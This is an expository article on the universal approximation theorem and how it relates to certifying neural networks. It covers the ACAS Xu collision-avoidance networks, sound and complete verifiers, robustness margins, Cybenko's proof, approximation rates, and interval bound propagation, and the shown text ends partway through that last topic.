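# Universal approximation by neural networks and its limits for certification

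## Accuracy and certified bounds: the terms needed

A neural network is a function built from many small arithmetic steps. The steps contain adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets so that the function fits a collection of examples. Engineers use networks to label images, make forecasts and steer machines. They often use a network in place of another function, called the target, which may be too large to store, too slow to compute or known only through samples.

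The universal approximation theorem, whose early versions date from 1989, concerns how close such a stand-in's output is to the target's at each input. Verifiers are programs that prove statements about a network's output over a whole region of inputs, nearly all of which nobody will ever try.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, raises questions of both accuracy and certified bounds. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so they tried replacing the table with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Accuracy here means how closely the networks match the table. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined the networks' outputs over whole regions of inputs. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and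 two speeds) and returns a score for each of five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One requirement covers situations where the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. In all such situations, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500, whatever the two angles are. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, because inputs between the simulated ones could still produce bad outputs.

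### Networks, targets and uniform error

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, without loops. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights A, adds a list of constants b (the biases), and applies an activation function f to every entry. The layer's output is f(Ax + b), which becomes the input of the next layer. Each entry of a layer's output belongs to one neuron. Most work on verification uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, R(x) = max(0, x), which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The last layer usually has no activation function.

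A small example comes from a set of lecture notes, Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*. A network with two inputs and three ReLUs computes

R(x₁ − x₂) + R(x₂) − R(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first adds whatever x₁ has in excess of it, so the network returns exactly the larger of its two inputs. For the input (3, 5) the three terms are 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. Bollig sets beside it a network of the same shape whose weights look more like the product of training:

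0.24·R(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·R(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·R(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07.

It is much harder to see what this one computes. Its output is 3.049 at (3, 2) and 9.026 at (4, 9), which suggests it approximates the maximum, but two examples are weak evidence.

The uniform error is a stricter measure. It is the largest gap |n(x) − f(x)| between network n and target f anywhere on a chosen domain. Suppose the target is the maximum of two inputs and the domain is the unit square, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The square divides into pieces on which Bollig's second network and the maximum are both linear, so the gap is largest at a corner of one of these pieces. Checking the corners shows that this is (1, 0), where the network returns about 1.148 instead of 1. The uniform error is therefore about 0.148.

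The usual assumptions that guarantee a largest gap exists are that the domain is compact and the functions are continuous. A compact domain is a closed and bounded set of inputs, such as the unit square with its edges included. A function is continuous at a point if, for any tolerance on the output, there is a distance such that inputs within that distance of the point give outputs within the tolerance. It is uniformly continuous if, for each tolerance, a single distance works at every point of the domain. The function 1/x on the numbers above 0 and up to 1 is continuous but not uniformly continuous, because the permitted distance shrinks to zero as x approaches 0. On a compact domain, every continuous function is uniformly continuous, so it can be approximated to any tolerance from its values on a fine enough finite grid. This is useful for building a network to match the function.

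Uniform error is also stricter than the accuracy figures people normally report, which are averages over test inputs or, for a classifier, the share of test inputs labeled correctly. Suppose the target is 0 everywhere between 0 and 1, and the network is also 0 except for a triangular spike of height 1 and width 0.001. The uniform error is 1, but the average error is only 0.0005, and a test on 100 random inputs will miss the spike about nine times out of ten.

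### Boxes, true ranges and certified bounds

Boxes are the regions that verifiers handle most easily. A box is defined by a lower and an upper limit on each input coordinate, and it contains every combination of values within those limits. The ACAS Xu requirement above describes a five-dimensional box once the limits it leaves open are set to the ends of the sensors' ranges. Other requirements in aviation have the same form. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate the remaining working life of a mechanical component. One property to prove is that the estimate stays within an expected range whenever the inputs stay within theirs.

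The true range of a function on a box is the interval from its smallest to its largest output there. A continuous function on a box takes every value in between, so its outputs fill the interval. On the unit square, the maximum function has the true range [0, 1], and Bollig's second network has roughly [0.07, 1.148]. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) calls computing these two end points, perhaps up to a small tolerance, the reachability problem.

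The uniform error limits how far each end of the network's true range can be from the target's. Suppose the uniform error is at most δ, and the target's smallest value on some box inside the domain is l. The network's output is then at least l − δ everywhere on the box, and at most l + δ at an input where the target equals l. So the network's smallest output is within δ of l, and the same argument works for the largest. In the example, the two ends move by 0.07 and 0.148, neither by more than the uniform error.

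The true range is hard to find because a box contains infinitely many inputs, and running the network on some of them guarantees nothing about its outputs on the rest. A verifier supplies a pair of certified bounds, which are the endpoints of an interval proven to contain every output of the network on the box. This interval can be much wider than the true range, by an amount that depends on the verifier and on the weights and layers the network uses to compute its function.

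### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if its certified bounds always contain the true range. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains that soundness is necessary because a proof that a property holds must cover every behaviour of the network. The width of the bounds also matters, because a verifier that returned "between minus infinity and plus infinity" for every network would be sound but useless.

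Suppose a network's true range on some box is [0, 1], and a sound verifier returns the certified bounds [−1, 2]. How useful these bounds are depends on the requirement being verified.

| Requirement on the box | Does it hold? | Do the bounds [−1, 2] prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| output below 2.5 | yes | yes |
| output below 1.5 | yes | no |
| output below 0.5 | no | no |

The requirement "output below 1.5" is true, but the bounds don't prove it. Someone who sees only the bounds cannot distinguish it from "output below 0.5", which is false. A sound verifier therefore needs a third answer besides yes and no. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a verifier as a function with three values: 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample (an input at which the requirement fails) and 0 for an inconclusive run. Some verifiers with loose bounds also return a suspect input when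 their proof fails. Running the network on that input is a quick way to check whether the requirement fails there. If the requirement holds, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls the input a spurious counterexample.

An incomplete verifier is sound but may fail to prove a true property because its bounds are loose. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, finds the exact range or decides any stated property. If the exact range is [0, 1], a complete verifier would prove that the output is below 1.5 and produce a counterexample to the claim that it is below 0.5.

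A complete verifier is certain to reach an answer only if it has enough time. Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues built, is complete, but it proved the requirement about distant intruders for only 41 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and ran out of time on the other four. On a different requirement it found a counterexample, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. So even a complete verifier gives all three answers in practice. The ACAS Xu networks are still used as a test, and the 2026 competition included 186 problems about them, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that a tool in the competition earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, got nothing for an unknown or a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

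The meaning of "complete" varies somewhat between papers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, treat soundness and completeness as independent, so a verifier is complete if it returns "true" for every true property, whether or not it is sound. A search for counterexamples that returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete in this sense, but unsafe. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, instead require a complete method never to return "unknown" and never to report a violation that does not exist. *E-Globe* (2026) presents an intermediate case, a verifier that is formally incomplete but bounds the exact answer within a small gap and leaves few cases undecided in practice.

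How much a network's accuracy helps with certification depends heavily on the verifier. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, observe that the classical universal approximation theorem is sufficient with a complete verifier. A small uniform error keeps the network's true range near the target's, and a complete verifier finds that range. But complete verifiers do not scale well to large networks. The fast methods, such as interval bound propagation, are incomplete, and for them a small uniform error does not determine how wide the certified bounds will be.

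All these definitions treat a network as a function of real numbers, computed exactly. A deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, and the order of the additions can also change a result. Szász and colleagues used this to build networks with hidden behaviour that only certain hardware or software settings trigger. Every verifier they tested produced proofs that held for the real-valued function but not for the running program. Theorems on approximation and certification are also about the real-valued function, so someone who certifies an aircraft must also show that the guarantees hold for the deployed program.

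### Robustness as a bound on a box

The ACAS Xu requirement limits an output directly, but much of the research on verification concerns classifiers, where it is less obvious what to bound. A classifier scores each possible label and assigns the one with the highest score. Nobody can define mathematically which images show a dog, so a verifier could not prove that the classifier is correct. It could instead prove that the classifier is robust, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the label.

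Albarghouthi uses MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and each pixel is a number between 0 and 1. If each pixel of an image c can change by at most ε, say 0.1, independently of the others, the possible images form a box in 784 dimensions, with pixel i ranging from cᵢ − ε to cᵢ + ε. This box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, a number with more than 230 digits, so testing them all is infeasible. It would also not be enough, since the worst image need not be a corner.

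Let t be the label that the network gives to c. The label stays the same on the whole box if the score for t stays above every other score, that is, if

score of t − score of j > 0

for every other label j and every image in the box. Szász and colleagues obtain these differences by adding one more layer to the network, which subtracts each score from the score of t. Robustness is then a question about output bounds on a box, just like the limit of 1,500 in the aircraft example: are the lower bounds of all the differences above 0?

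It matters that the bounds apply to the differences between scores, because separate ranges, even exact ones, lose the connection between the scores. Suppose the score of t ranges over [2, 4] on the box, and the only other score ranges over [1, 3]. These intervals overlap, so they alone can't rule out a change of label. But if the second score is always exactly 1 less than the first, the difference is 1 throughout and the label never changes.

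The margin is the smallest difference on the box. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes a complete verifier as one that computes the margin exactly, and an incomplete verifier as one that computes a lower bound on it, which is easier to compute. If the margin is 0.3 and the lower bound is 0.1, the incomplete verifier has proved robustness. If the lower bound is −0.2, the image is still robust, but the verifier hasn't proved it. A classifier can be robust in this sense and still be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels a 7 as a 1, and gives every other image in the box the same label, is robust there, and a verifier may well be able to prove it.

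## 1989 to 1999: the universal approximation theorem and what it guarantees

Replacing a lookup table with a network makes sense only if some network comes close to the table. The earliest networks often could not do this. They had no hidden layer (neurons between the inputs and the output neuron), so they could compute only σ(w · x − θ), where w · x is a weighted sum of the inputs, θ is a threshold (a bias with its sign reversed) and σ is the activation function. Pinkus (1999), in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, gives an example in which the network should output 1 at two opposite corners of a square and 0 at the other two. If σ is increasing, every choice of weights misses at least one of the four values by 1/2 or more.

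A hidden layer removes this limit. With N neurons in one hidden layer, a network computes

c₁σ(w₁ · x − θ₁) + … + c_Nσ(w_N · x − θ_N),

where each neuron has its own weights and threshold, and the numbers cᵢ are output weights. By the late 1980s such networks were doing well in applications, and several mathematicians set out to learn whether this was luck.

### The theorems of 1989

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the theorem for every continuous σ that is sigmoidal, meaning that it tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right, as the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) does. For any continuous target f on the unit cube (all points whose d coordinates lie between 0 and 1) and any tolerance ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer has an output within ε of f(x) at every x in the cube, so the theorem concerns the uniform error rather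 than an average.

Two other papers independently reached nearly the same result. Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, assumed a continuous, bounded and increasing activation function, and covered any compact domain and any fixed number of hidden layers. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, also allowed activation functions with jumps, as long as they rise from 0 to 1 without falling. The journals received the three manuscripts within six months of each other in 1988.

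The methods have little in common. Funahashi wrote the target as an integral over infinitely many neurons and then replaced the integral with a finite sum. Hornik and colleagues first allowed products of neurons' outputs, so that they could apply a standard theorem about polynomials. They then used cosines to remove the products, since a product of two cosines is half the sum of two others. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) gives an intuition that requires neither method. Each neuron can approximate a step, and many small steps form a staircase that follows the target.

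The ReLU, R(t), is not sigmoidal because it grows without limit, but the difference R(t) − R(t − 1) is sigmoidal. It equals 0 for negative t, rises to 1 as t goes from 0 to 1, and stays there. Funahashi lists this ramp among the permitted activation functions, so two ReLUs can replace one sigmoidal neuron.

All three theorems guarantee approximation, but exact equality is usually impossible. As Funahashi notes, a network of logistic neurons computes an analytic (very smooth) function, whatever its weights. It therefore cannot equal |x − 0.5| on [0, 1], which has a corner, although it can approximate it arbitrarily closely. A ReLU network can represent this particular function exactly, as R(x − 0.5) + R(0.5 − x).

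### Cybenko's proof

Cybenko argues by contradiction, using standard tools from functional analysis. Let S be the set of all functions that networks with one hidden layer compute on the cube. Sums and multiples of these networks are also networks with one hidden layer, so S is a linear space. Cybenko then adds to S every function that the networks can approximate to any tolerance, and supposes that the enlarged set still lacks some continuous function.

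The Hahn–Banach theorem then guarantees a linear functional L that is zero on the whole enlarged set but not on all continuous functions. A linear functional is a rule that assigns a number to each function and preserves sums and multiples. One example, for functions on [0, 1], is L(h) = h(0.2) − h(0.7).

The Riesz representation theorem puts L into a concrete form. For some signed measure μ, which is a way of spreading positive and negative weight over the cube, L(h) is the integral of h against μ. In the example, μ has weight +1 at 0.2 and weight −1 at 0.7. Since L is not zero on all functions, μ is not the zero measure. Yet every single neuron belongs to S, so

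∫ σ(w · x − θ) dμ(x) = 0 for every w and θ.

What remains is to show that no μ except zero can satisfy this. Cybenko makes the neurons steeper and steeper by looking at σ(λ(w · x − θ) + φ) as λ grows. On the side of the cube where w · x > θ, the value tends to 1. On the other side it tends to 0, and on the dividing plane it stays at σ(φ). The integral is zero for every λ, so it is zero in the limit too:

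μ(side) + σ(φ) · μ(plane) = 0 for every φ.

Letting φ go to minus infinity makes σ(φ) vanish, so the side has measure zero, and therefore the plane does too. This is already enough to rule out the example. The half-line above 0.45 contains only the weight at 0.7, so its measure is −1, and a steep enough sigmoid centred at 0.45 gives a nonzero integral.

In higher dimensions, the proof must also rule out a nonzero μ whose positive and negative weights cancel on every half-space. Cybenko fixes a direction w and subtracts one half-space from another, which shows that every slab a < w · x ≤ b has measure zero. Any bounded function of w · x is close to a sum of constants on thin slabs, so its integral is also zero, including those of cos(w · x) and sin(w · x). Since w was arbitrary, the Fourier transform of μ is zero at every frequency. Only the zero measure has that property, which contradicts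 the choice of L.

The argument is short and covers all dimensions at once, but it does not give the weights of any approximating network.

### Which activation functions work

Over the next few years, others extended the list of suitable activation functions, until Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) found the exact condition in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*. They assumed that the activation function σ is bounded on every finite interval and that the closure of its set of discontinuities has measure zero. Under these assumptions, networks with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function on every compact domain if and only if σ is not a polynomial. Pinkus later remarked that, for continuous σ, this condition can essentially be found in a 1944 work by Schwartz.

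The easy direction is that networks with one hidden layer are not universal approximators if their activation function σ is a polynomial. For example, if σ(t) = t², every such network is a polynomial of degree at most 2, however many neurons it has, so it cannot closely approximate a function like sin(10x).

For the other direction, suppose first that there is one input and that σ has derivatives of every order. The expression

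[σ((w + h)x + θ) − σ(wx + θ)] / h

is a network with two neurons. As h shrinks, it tends to xσ′(wx + θ), which at w = 0 is just x times the constant σ′(θ). Repeating the step k times gives xᵏ times the k-th derivative of σ at θ. Since σ is not a polynomial, for each k there is a θ at which that derivative is not zero. So networks can approximate every power of x, therefore every polynomial, and therefore, by Weierstrass's classical theorem, every continuous function on an interval. If σ has corners or jumps, Leshno and colleagues first smooth it by averaging shifted copies, which is again something that a sum of neurons can imitate.

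Several inputs reduce to one. Pinkus proves that every polynomial in several variables is a sum of one-variable polynomials applied to weighted sums of the inputs. For instance,

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

A network that can square a number can therefore also multiply two.

Without thresholds, a network with σ(t) = sin t is always an odd function, one that changes sign when x does. Leshno and colleagues observe that such networks can't approximate cos x on [−1, 1], even though the sine is continuous, bounded and not a polynomial. Adding a threshold fixes this, because sin(x + π/2) = cos x.

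### A network built by hand

With one input and ReLUs, we can write the network down. For any continuous target f on [0, 1] and tolerance ε > 0, uniform continuity gives a whole number k such that f changes by at most ε between any two points no more than h = 1/k apart. We cut [0, 1] into k equal pieces and join the values of f at the ends of the pieces with straight lines. On each piece, the line stays between the values of f at the two ends. Both values are within ε of f(x) at every point x in the piece, so the line is too.

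It remains to write the line as a network. Let sᵢ be its slope between ih and (i + 1)h. Then

n(x) = f(0) + s₀R(x) + (s₁ − s₀)R(x − h) + … + (s_{k−1} − s_{k−2})R(x − (k − 1)h).

Each ReLU is 0 until x reaches its cut point, and from there on it adds the line's change in slope at that point. This completes the proof for one input, with a network of k neurons.

Take f(x) = x(1 − x), a single arch that rises from 0 to 0.25 at the middle and falls back to 0. Its joined-up line has slope 1 − (2i + 1)h on piece i, so the first slope is 1 − h and every later change of slope is −2h:

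n(x) = (1 − h)R(x) − 2h[R(x − h) + R(x − 2h) + … + R(x − (k − 1)h)].

For k = 10 the coefficients are 0.9 and −0.2. At x = 0.5, the first term is 0.45 and the four active ReLUs sum to 1, so the output is 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25, which matches the target exactly. At x = 0.55, the output is 0.495 − 0.25 = 0.245, while the target is 0.2475.

That is also the worst case. On a piece from a to a + h, the difference f(x) − n(x) is (x − a)(a + h − x), which has its maximum, h²/4, at the midpoint. With ten pieces the uniform error is 0.0025. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gets the same value for x² from the standard formula for straight-line interpolation, which bounds the error by h² times the largest second derivative, divided by 8. The general argument with uniform continuity gives a much weaker bound of 0.09 for ten pieces, because the target changes by as much as 0.09 over a distance of 0.1.

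The same idea works for products, because x₁x₂ = ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²]. On the unit square, x₁ + x₂ runs from 0 to 2 and x₁ − x₂ from −1 to 1. A network can approximate each square with straight pieces of width 0.1, using 20 ReLUs per square. Each approximation is too large by between 0 and 0.0025, so their difference is off by at most 0.0025 in either direction. Multiplying by ¼ reduces this to 0.000625, so 40 neurons can multiply two numbers between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.000625.

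### From uniform error to true ranges

If the uniform error is at most δ, then on every box in the domain, both ends of the network's true range lie within δ of the corresponding ends of the target's range.

The bound is sharp. On the box [0.45, 0.55], the target x(1 − x) has the range [0.2475, 0.25] and the ten-piece network has the range [0.245, 0.25], so the lower ends differ by the full 0.0025. The two ranges need not even overlap. On [0.549, 0.551], the target's range is about [0.2474, 0.2476] and the network's is [0.2449, 0.2451], because the network's output is slightly too low throughout the box.

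The converse also holds. If the ends of the two ranges are within δ of each other on every box, then the outputs are within δ at every point, because a single point is also a box and its range is just the output there. Baader and colleagues use the same observation to recover the classical theorem from their own. Uniform accuracy is therefore equivalent to accuracy of the true ranges, and the 1989 theorems already give the best possible guarantee about those ranges. A fast verifier instead computes bounds on the true range, and these can be loose even on the ten-piece network, where the true range is easy to work out by hand.

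For a classifier, the margin replaces the range. If every network score is within δ of its target, the difference between any two scores is within 2δ of the corresponding target difference. So if the target's margin for one class is greater than 2δ throughout a box, the network also predicts that class throughout the box and is therefore robust there.

All this requires knowing δ. For the arch, we can find it with a line of algebra. For a trained network, finding δ means bounding |n(x) − f(x)| over the whole domain. This is itself a verification problem, and often an impossible one, because the target may exist only as a set of examples. People instead measure the error on those examples.

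### Average error and test points

A small average error does not guarantee that the ranges are close. If the earlier spike of height 1 over a target of 0 is narrowed to a base of 0.000001, the average error falls to 0.0000005. Three ReLUs with output weights of 2 million, −4 million and 2 million can produce this spike. On any box that contains it, the target's range is [0, 0] and the network's is [0, 1], so the upper end is off by 1. A set of a million random test inputs would miss the spike entirely more than a third of the time.

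Squaring the error before averaging, as statisticians usually do, doesn't help. The average squared error of the spike is about 0.00000033.

Perfect agreement on a test set is just as weak. Hornik and colleagues showed that N hidden neurons can match any values at N given points exactly if the squashing function reaches 0 and 1. Pinkus proved the same for every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial. For example, given a test set of 10,000 inputs and one extra input anywhere between them, a network with 10,001 hidden neurons can agree with the target on the whole test set and return 1,000 at the extra input. So the test results alone give no bound on the network's output between test points. A bound requires more information about the network, such as a limit on how steeply its output can change.

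Hornik and colleagues' second theorem covers more functions than the first: all Borel measurable functions, which include nearly every function that could arise in practice, continuous or not. It guarantees that the network's output is close to the target except on a set of inputs with small probability. Because the theorem allows the output to spike on that set, the theorem about continuous functions is more useful for bounding ranges.

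### Why the domain is compact and the target continuous

The theorem needs both conditions. Suppose the domain is the whole real line and the target is sin x. A ReLU network with one input has finitely many corners, and beyond the last one its graph is a straight line. If that line slopes, the error grows without limit. If it is flat, the uniform error is at least 1, because the sine keeps oscillating between −1 and 1. The output of a network with logistic neurons approaches a constant as x moves far from 0, so its uniform error is also at least 1.

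The guarantee also fails on a bounded domain that is missing an edge point. The function sin(1/x), on the numbers above 0 and up to 1, swings between −1 and 1 infinitely often as x approaches 0. A continuous network approaches a single value there, so its uniform error is again at least 1, whatever that value is. Compactness is a mild requirement in engineering, because a sensor has a lowest and a highest reading and pixel values run from 0 to 1 inclusive.

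Continuity is more of a restriction. Suppose the target jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and a continuous network approximates it with uniform error e. The network's output is at most e just left of the jump and at least 1 − e just right of it. By continuity, the output at 0.5 must satisfy both bounds, so e is at least 1/2. Adding neurons can make the transition steeper but cannot bring the uniform error below 1/2.

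Labels jump in this way, which makes classification the difficult case. One of Cybenko's two answers is that, for any division of the cube into finitely many measurable classes, some network classifies every input correctly except on a set whose total volume is as small as one likes. But Cybenko points out that the theorem does not guarantee where the misclassified inputs lie. They could be in the middle of a box that someone wants to certify.

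The other answer allows errors near the boundary but rules them out everywhere else. Let D be a closed region of inputs whose correct label is "yes", and let s be a small distance. The target function is 1 on D, falls linearly with distance from D, and is 0 at distance s and beyond. It is continuous, so a network can approximate it with a uniform error below 1/2. If the network answers "yes" when its output is at least 1/2, it is right on all of D and at every point at least s away from D, and can be wrong only in the thin layer between. So if there is a gap between the classes, a network can be correct on every input in both classes, not just on most of them.

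### How many neurons

Cybenko's theorem gives no upper limit on the number of neurons a network may need. Cybenko suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms", and Hornik and colleagues left the number needed as a question for further research. As Pinkus puts it, density (the existence of good approximations) does not imply an efficient way of approximating.

Ten years later, Pinkus reported nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the error for smooth functions. The bounds apply to the family of functions of d inputs (d at least 2), defined on a ball, with derivatives up to order m of size at most 1. Mhaskar proved that a network with N logistic neurons in one hidden layer can approximate every function in this family with error at most a constant times N^(−m/d). Maiorov and Meir proved that the error for the worst function is at least a constant times (N log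 N)^(−m/d), so Mhaskar's bound can be improved by at most a logarithmic factor. Both bounds hold whether the error is measured by its maximum over the ball or by an average.

The exponent determines how quickly the number of neurons needed grows with the number of inputs. If only first derivatives are bounded (m = 1), halving the error takes about 2ᵈ times as many neurons, which is a factor of 32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and 2⁷⁸⁴ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. This is the curse of dimensionality, and it applies to the worst function in a large family, so one way to avoid it is to consider a smaller family.

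Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, did this by breaking the target into waves with the Fourier transform. Let C be the total size of the waves, each multiplied by its frequency. For the target cos(5x₁), for example, C is 5. On a ball of radius ρ, some network with N sigmoidal neurons has an average squared error of at most

(2ρC)² / N.

The number of inputs, d, does not appear in the exponent. In the proof, a target with finite C is an average over infinitely many sigmoidal neurons. If N of them are drawn at random from the right distribution, the squared error falls like 1/N, as it does when a pollster samples N voters. This requires neurons that adapt to the target. If someone fixes N functions in advance and adjusts only their output weights, the worst-case squared error for the same family falls no faster than N^(−2/d). With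 ten inputs, a tenfold reduction then takes 100,000 times as many terms, whereas Barron's networks need ten times as many neurons.

Barron also reports that for d > 1, sigmoidal networks cannot achieve a worst-case rate better than N^(−(1 + 2/d)) on this family, which for large d is barely better than 1/N.

According to Pinkus, Barron's result set off "an unfortunate discussion" about whether it had defeated the curse of dimensionality. Barron's own paper notes that the constant C can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, in which case N must as well. The bound is also on the average squared error, which can be small even when the network has the spike. Barron mentions refinements for the uniform error, which a verifier would need to draw conclusions about ranges.

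### What depth changes

The results so far concern networks with one hidden layer, and in 1999 Pinkus wrote that relatively little was known about the benefits of using more. Much of the later work studies deep ReLU networks. Yarotsky's *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016; journal version 2017) is a good starting point. It approximates x² on [0, 1] with error ε using a network whose depth and size grow only like ln(1/ε).

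The construction starts from a hat function g, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second. Three ReLUs compute it:

g(x) = 2R(x) − 4R(x − ½) + 2R(x − 1).

Feeding the output of g into another copy of g gives two hats side by side, a third copy gives four, and so on. Each new layer doubles the number of teeth. Call the result after j layers gⱼ. Then

x(1 − x) ≈ g₁(x)/4 + g₂(x)/16 + … + g_J(x)/4ᴶ,

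and subtracting this from x gives x². At x = 0.3, for instance, the first three hats are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, so the sum is 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.00625 = 0.20625, and the target is 0.21.

The sum is exactly the joined-up line with 2ᴶ equal pieces. For k = 2ᴶ, the deep network and the network with one hidden layer therefore compute the same function on [0, 1], with uniform error h²/4, but they use different weights and compute it in a different order. For an error of 10⁻¹², the deep network constructed in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* needs 100 neurons, in 20 hidden layers of at most 5 each, while the network with one hidden layer needs 500,000.

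A network that can approximate squares can also approximate products, and therefore polynomials, which can be pieced together to approximate any smooth function. Yarotsky used this to construct a network of size proportional to ε^(−d/m) ln(1/ε) for every target with d inputs and bounded derivatives up to order m. Pinkus reported the same exponent for a single hidden layer, so depth does not remove the curse of dimensionality in the general case. A lower bound in Yarotsky's paper shows that network size cannot be limited to a power of ln(1/ε) for all functions with only finitely many derivatives, so the arch is a special case.

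For targets assumed only to be continuous, Yarotsky proved in 2018 that very deep ReLU networks, whose depth grows in proportion to their size W, can reduce the error to roughly the most the target can change over a distance of W^(−2/d). *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (2019) cites the theorem in this form. If the target's slope is at most 1, halving the error multiplies the network's size by about 2^(d/2), or 5.7 for five inputs.

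Since then, researchers have looked for the best possible exponents, one family of functions at a time. *Some Super-approximation Rates of ReLU Neural Networks for Korobov Functions* (2025) cites optimal or nearly optimal rates for Sobolev, Besov and Korobov spaces, which differ in how they measure smoothness. Some of these rates apply only to average error, so any conclusion about a range on a box depends on which norm the rate uses.

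### Weights and training

Counting neurons can mislead if the weights can take any value. Pinkus describes an extreme example, due to Maiorov and Pinkus. With a particular smooth, strictly increasing sigmoidal activation function, a network with two hidden layers, of 2d + 1 and 4d + 3 neurons, can approximate every continuous function on the d-dimensional cube to any tolerance. For five inputs that is 11 and 23 neurons, however complicated the target. The construction takes a countable set of functions that come arbitrarily close to every continuous function of one variable, and builds a slightly altered copy of each into a different stretch of the activation function. A threshold then selects the stretch. All the complexity is in the activation function and the size of the threshold, and Pinkus does not recommend using the construction.

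Ordinary activation functions involve a milder form of the same tradeoff. In the proof by Leshno and colleagues, the weights inside the neurons can be arbitrarily small. To approximate x² this way, one takes a second difference of neurons whose inner weights are h and divides by h². With h = 0.01, the output weights are about 10,000, and the large terms nearly cancel. The result may be very accurate in exact arithmetic, but such large weights increase rounding errors and widen the bounds from a verifier that doesn't account for the cancellation. In Barron's theorem, the absolute values of the output weights add up to at most 2ρC, but the inner weights must be allowed to grow with N to keep the rate. The classical theorem doesn't address weight size, rounding errors or verifier bounds.

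The theorem also does not guarantee that training will succeed. Hornik and colleagues concluded that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden neurons, or a target that the inputs do not determine. This is correct, but "inadequate learning" includes the possibility that no practical procedure finds the weights. Using a lemma by Jones, Barron could reduce the search to one neuron at a time and still keep the 1/N rate. Yet each of these smaller searches is still a hard optimization over d weights and a threshold, and in 1993 Barron knew of no algorithm that provably produces accurate estimates for this family in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

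## 2017 to 2019: how verifiers compute bounds over a region

By the early 2010s, trained networks were labeling images accurately. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that small, carefully chosen changes to an image could make such a network mislabel it with high confidence. Researchers call the changed images adversarial examples.

Many people responded by training networks to withstand known attacks, but stronger attacks soon broke many of these defences. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows that a network can survive an attack and still be vulnerable. Its example is a small, apparently robust network given an image of an 8, in which each pixel could change by up to 0.1. The attack was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that most harms the correct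 label while staying within that limit. After 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, the network still labelled the image 8. An exhaustive search of the same region found an image that the network labels 2.

An attack can find a counterexample but cannot prove that none exists, so proofs required separate programs. Katz and colleagues report that dedicated tools before 2017 could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, whereas each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons.

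The ramp R(x) − R(x − 1) is small enough to verify by hand. Call its two neurons p = R(x) and q = R(x − 1), so the output is p − q. On the box [−1, 4], the output's true range is [0, 1]. The input of p lies in [−1, 4] and the input of q in [−2, 3], so both neurons are unstable, meaning their inputs can be negative or positive.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, passes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron through the network. It needs three rules:

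[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

w·[a, b] = [wa, wb] if w ≥ 0, and [wb, wa] if w < 0

R([a, b]) = [R(a), R(b)]

The last rule works because the ReLU never decreases, so its smallest and largest outputs come from the ends of the interval.

Bounds for a whole layer Ax + b are faster to compute if each interval is stored as a midpoint m and a radius r (half the width). The new midpoints are Am + b and the new radii are |A|r, where |A| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [1, 3]. The midpoints are 0.5 and 2, and the radii are 0.5 and 1. The new midpoint is 1 − 6 = −5 and the new radius is 1 + 3 = 4, which gives the interval [−9, −1]. Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole method takes about twice as much computation as running the network on one input.

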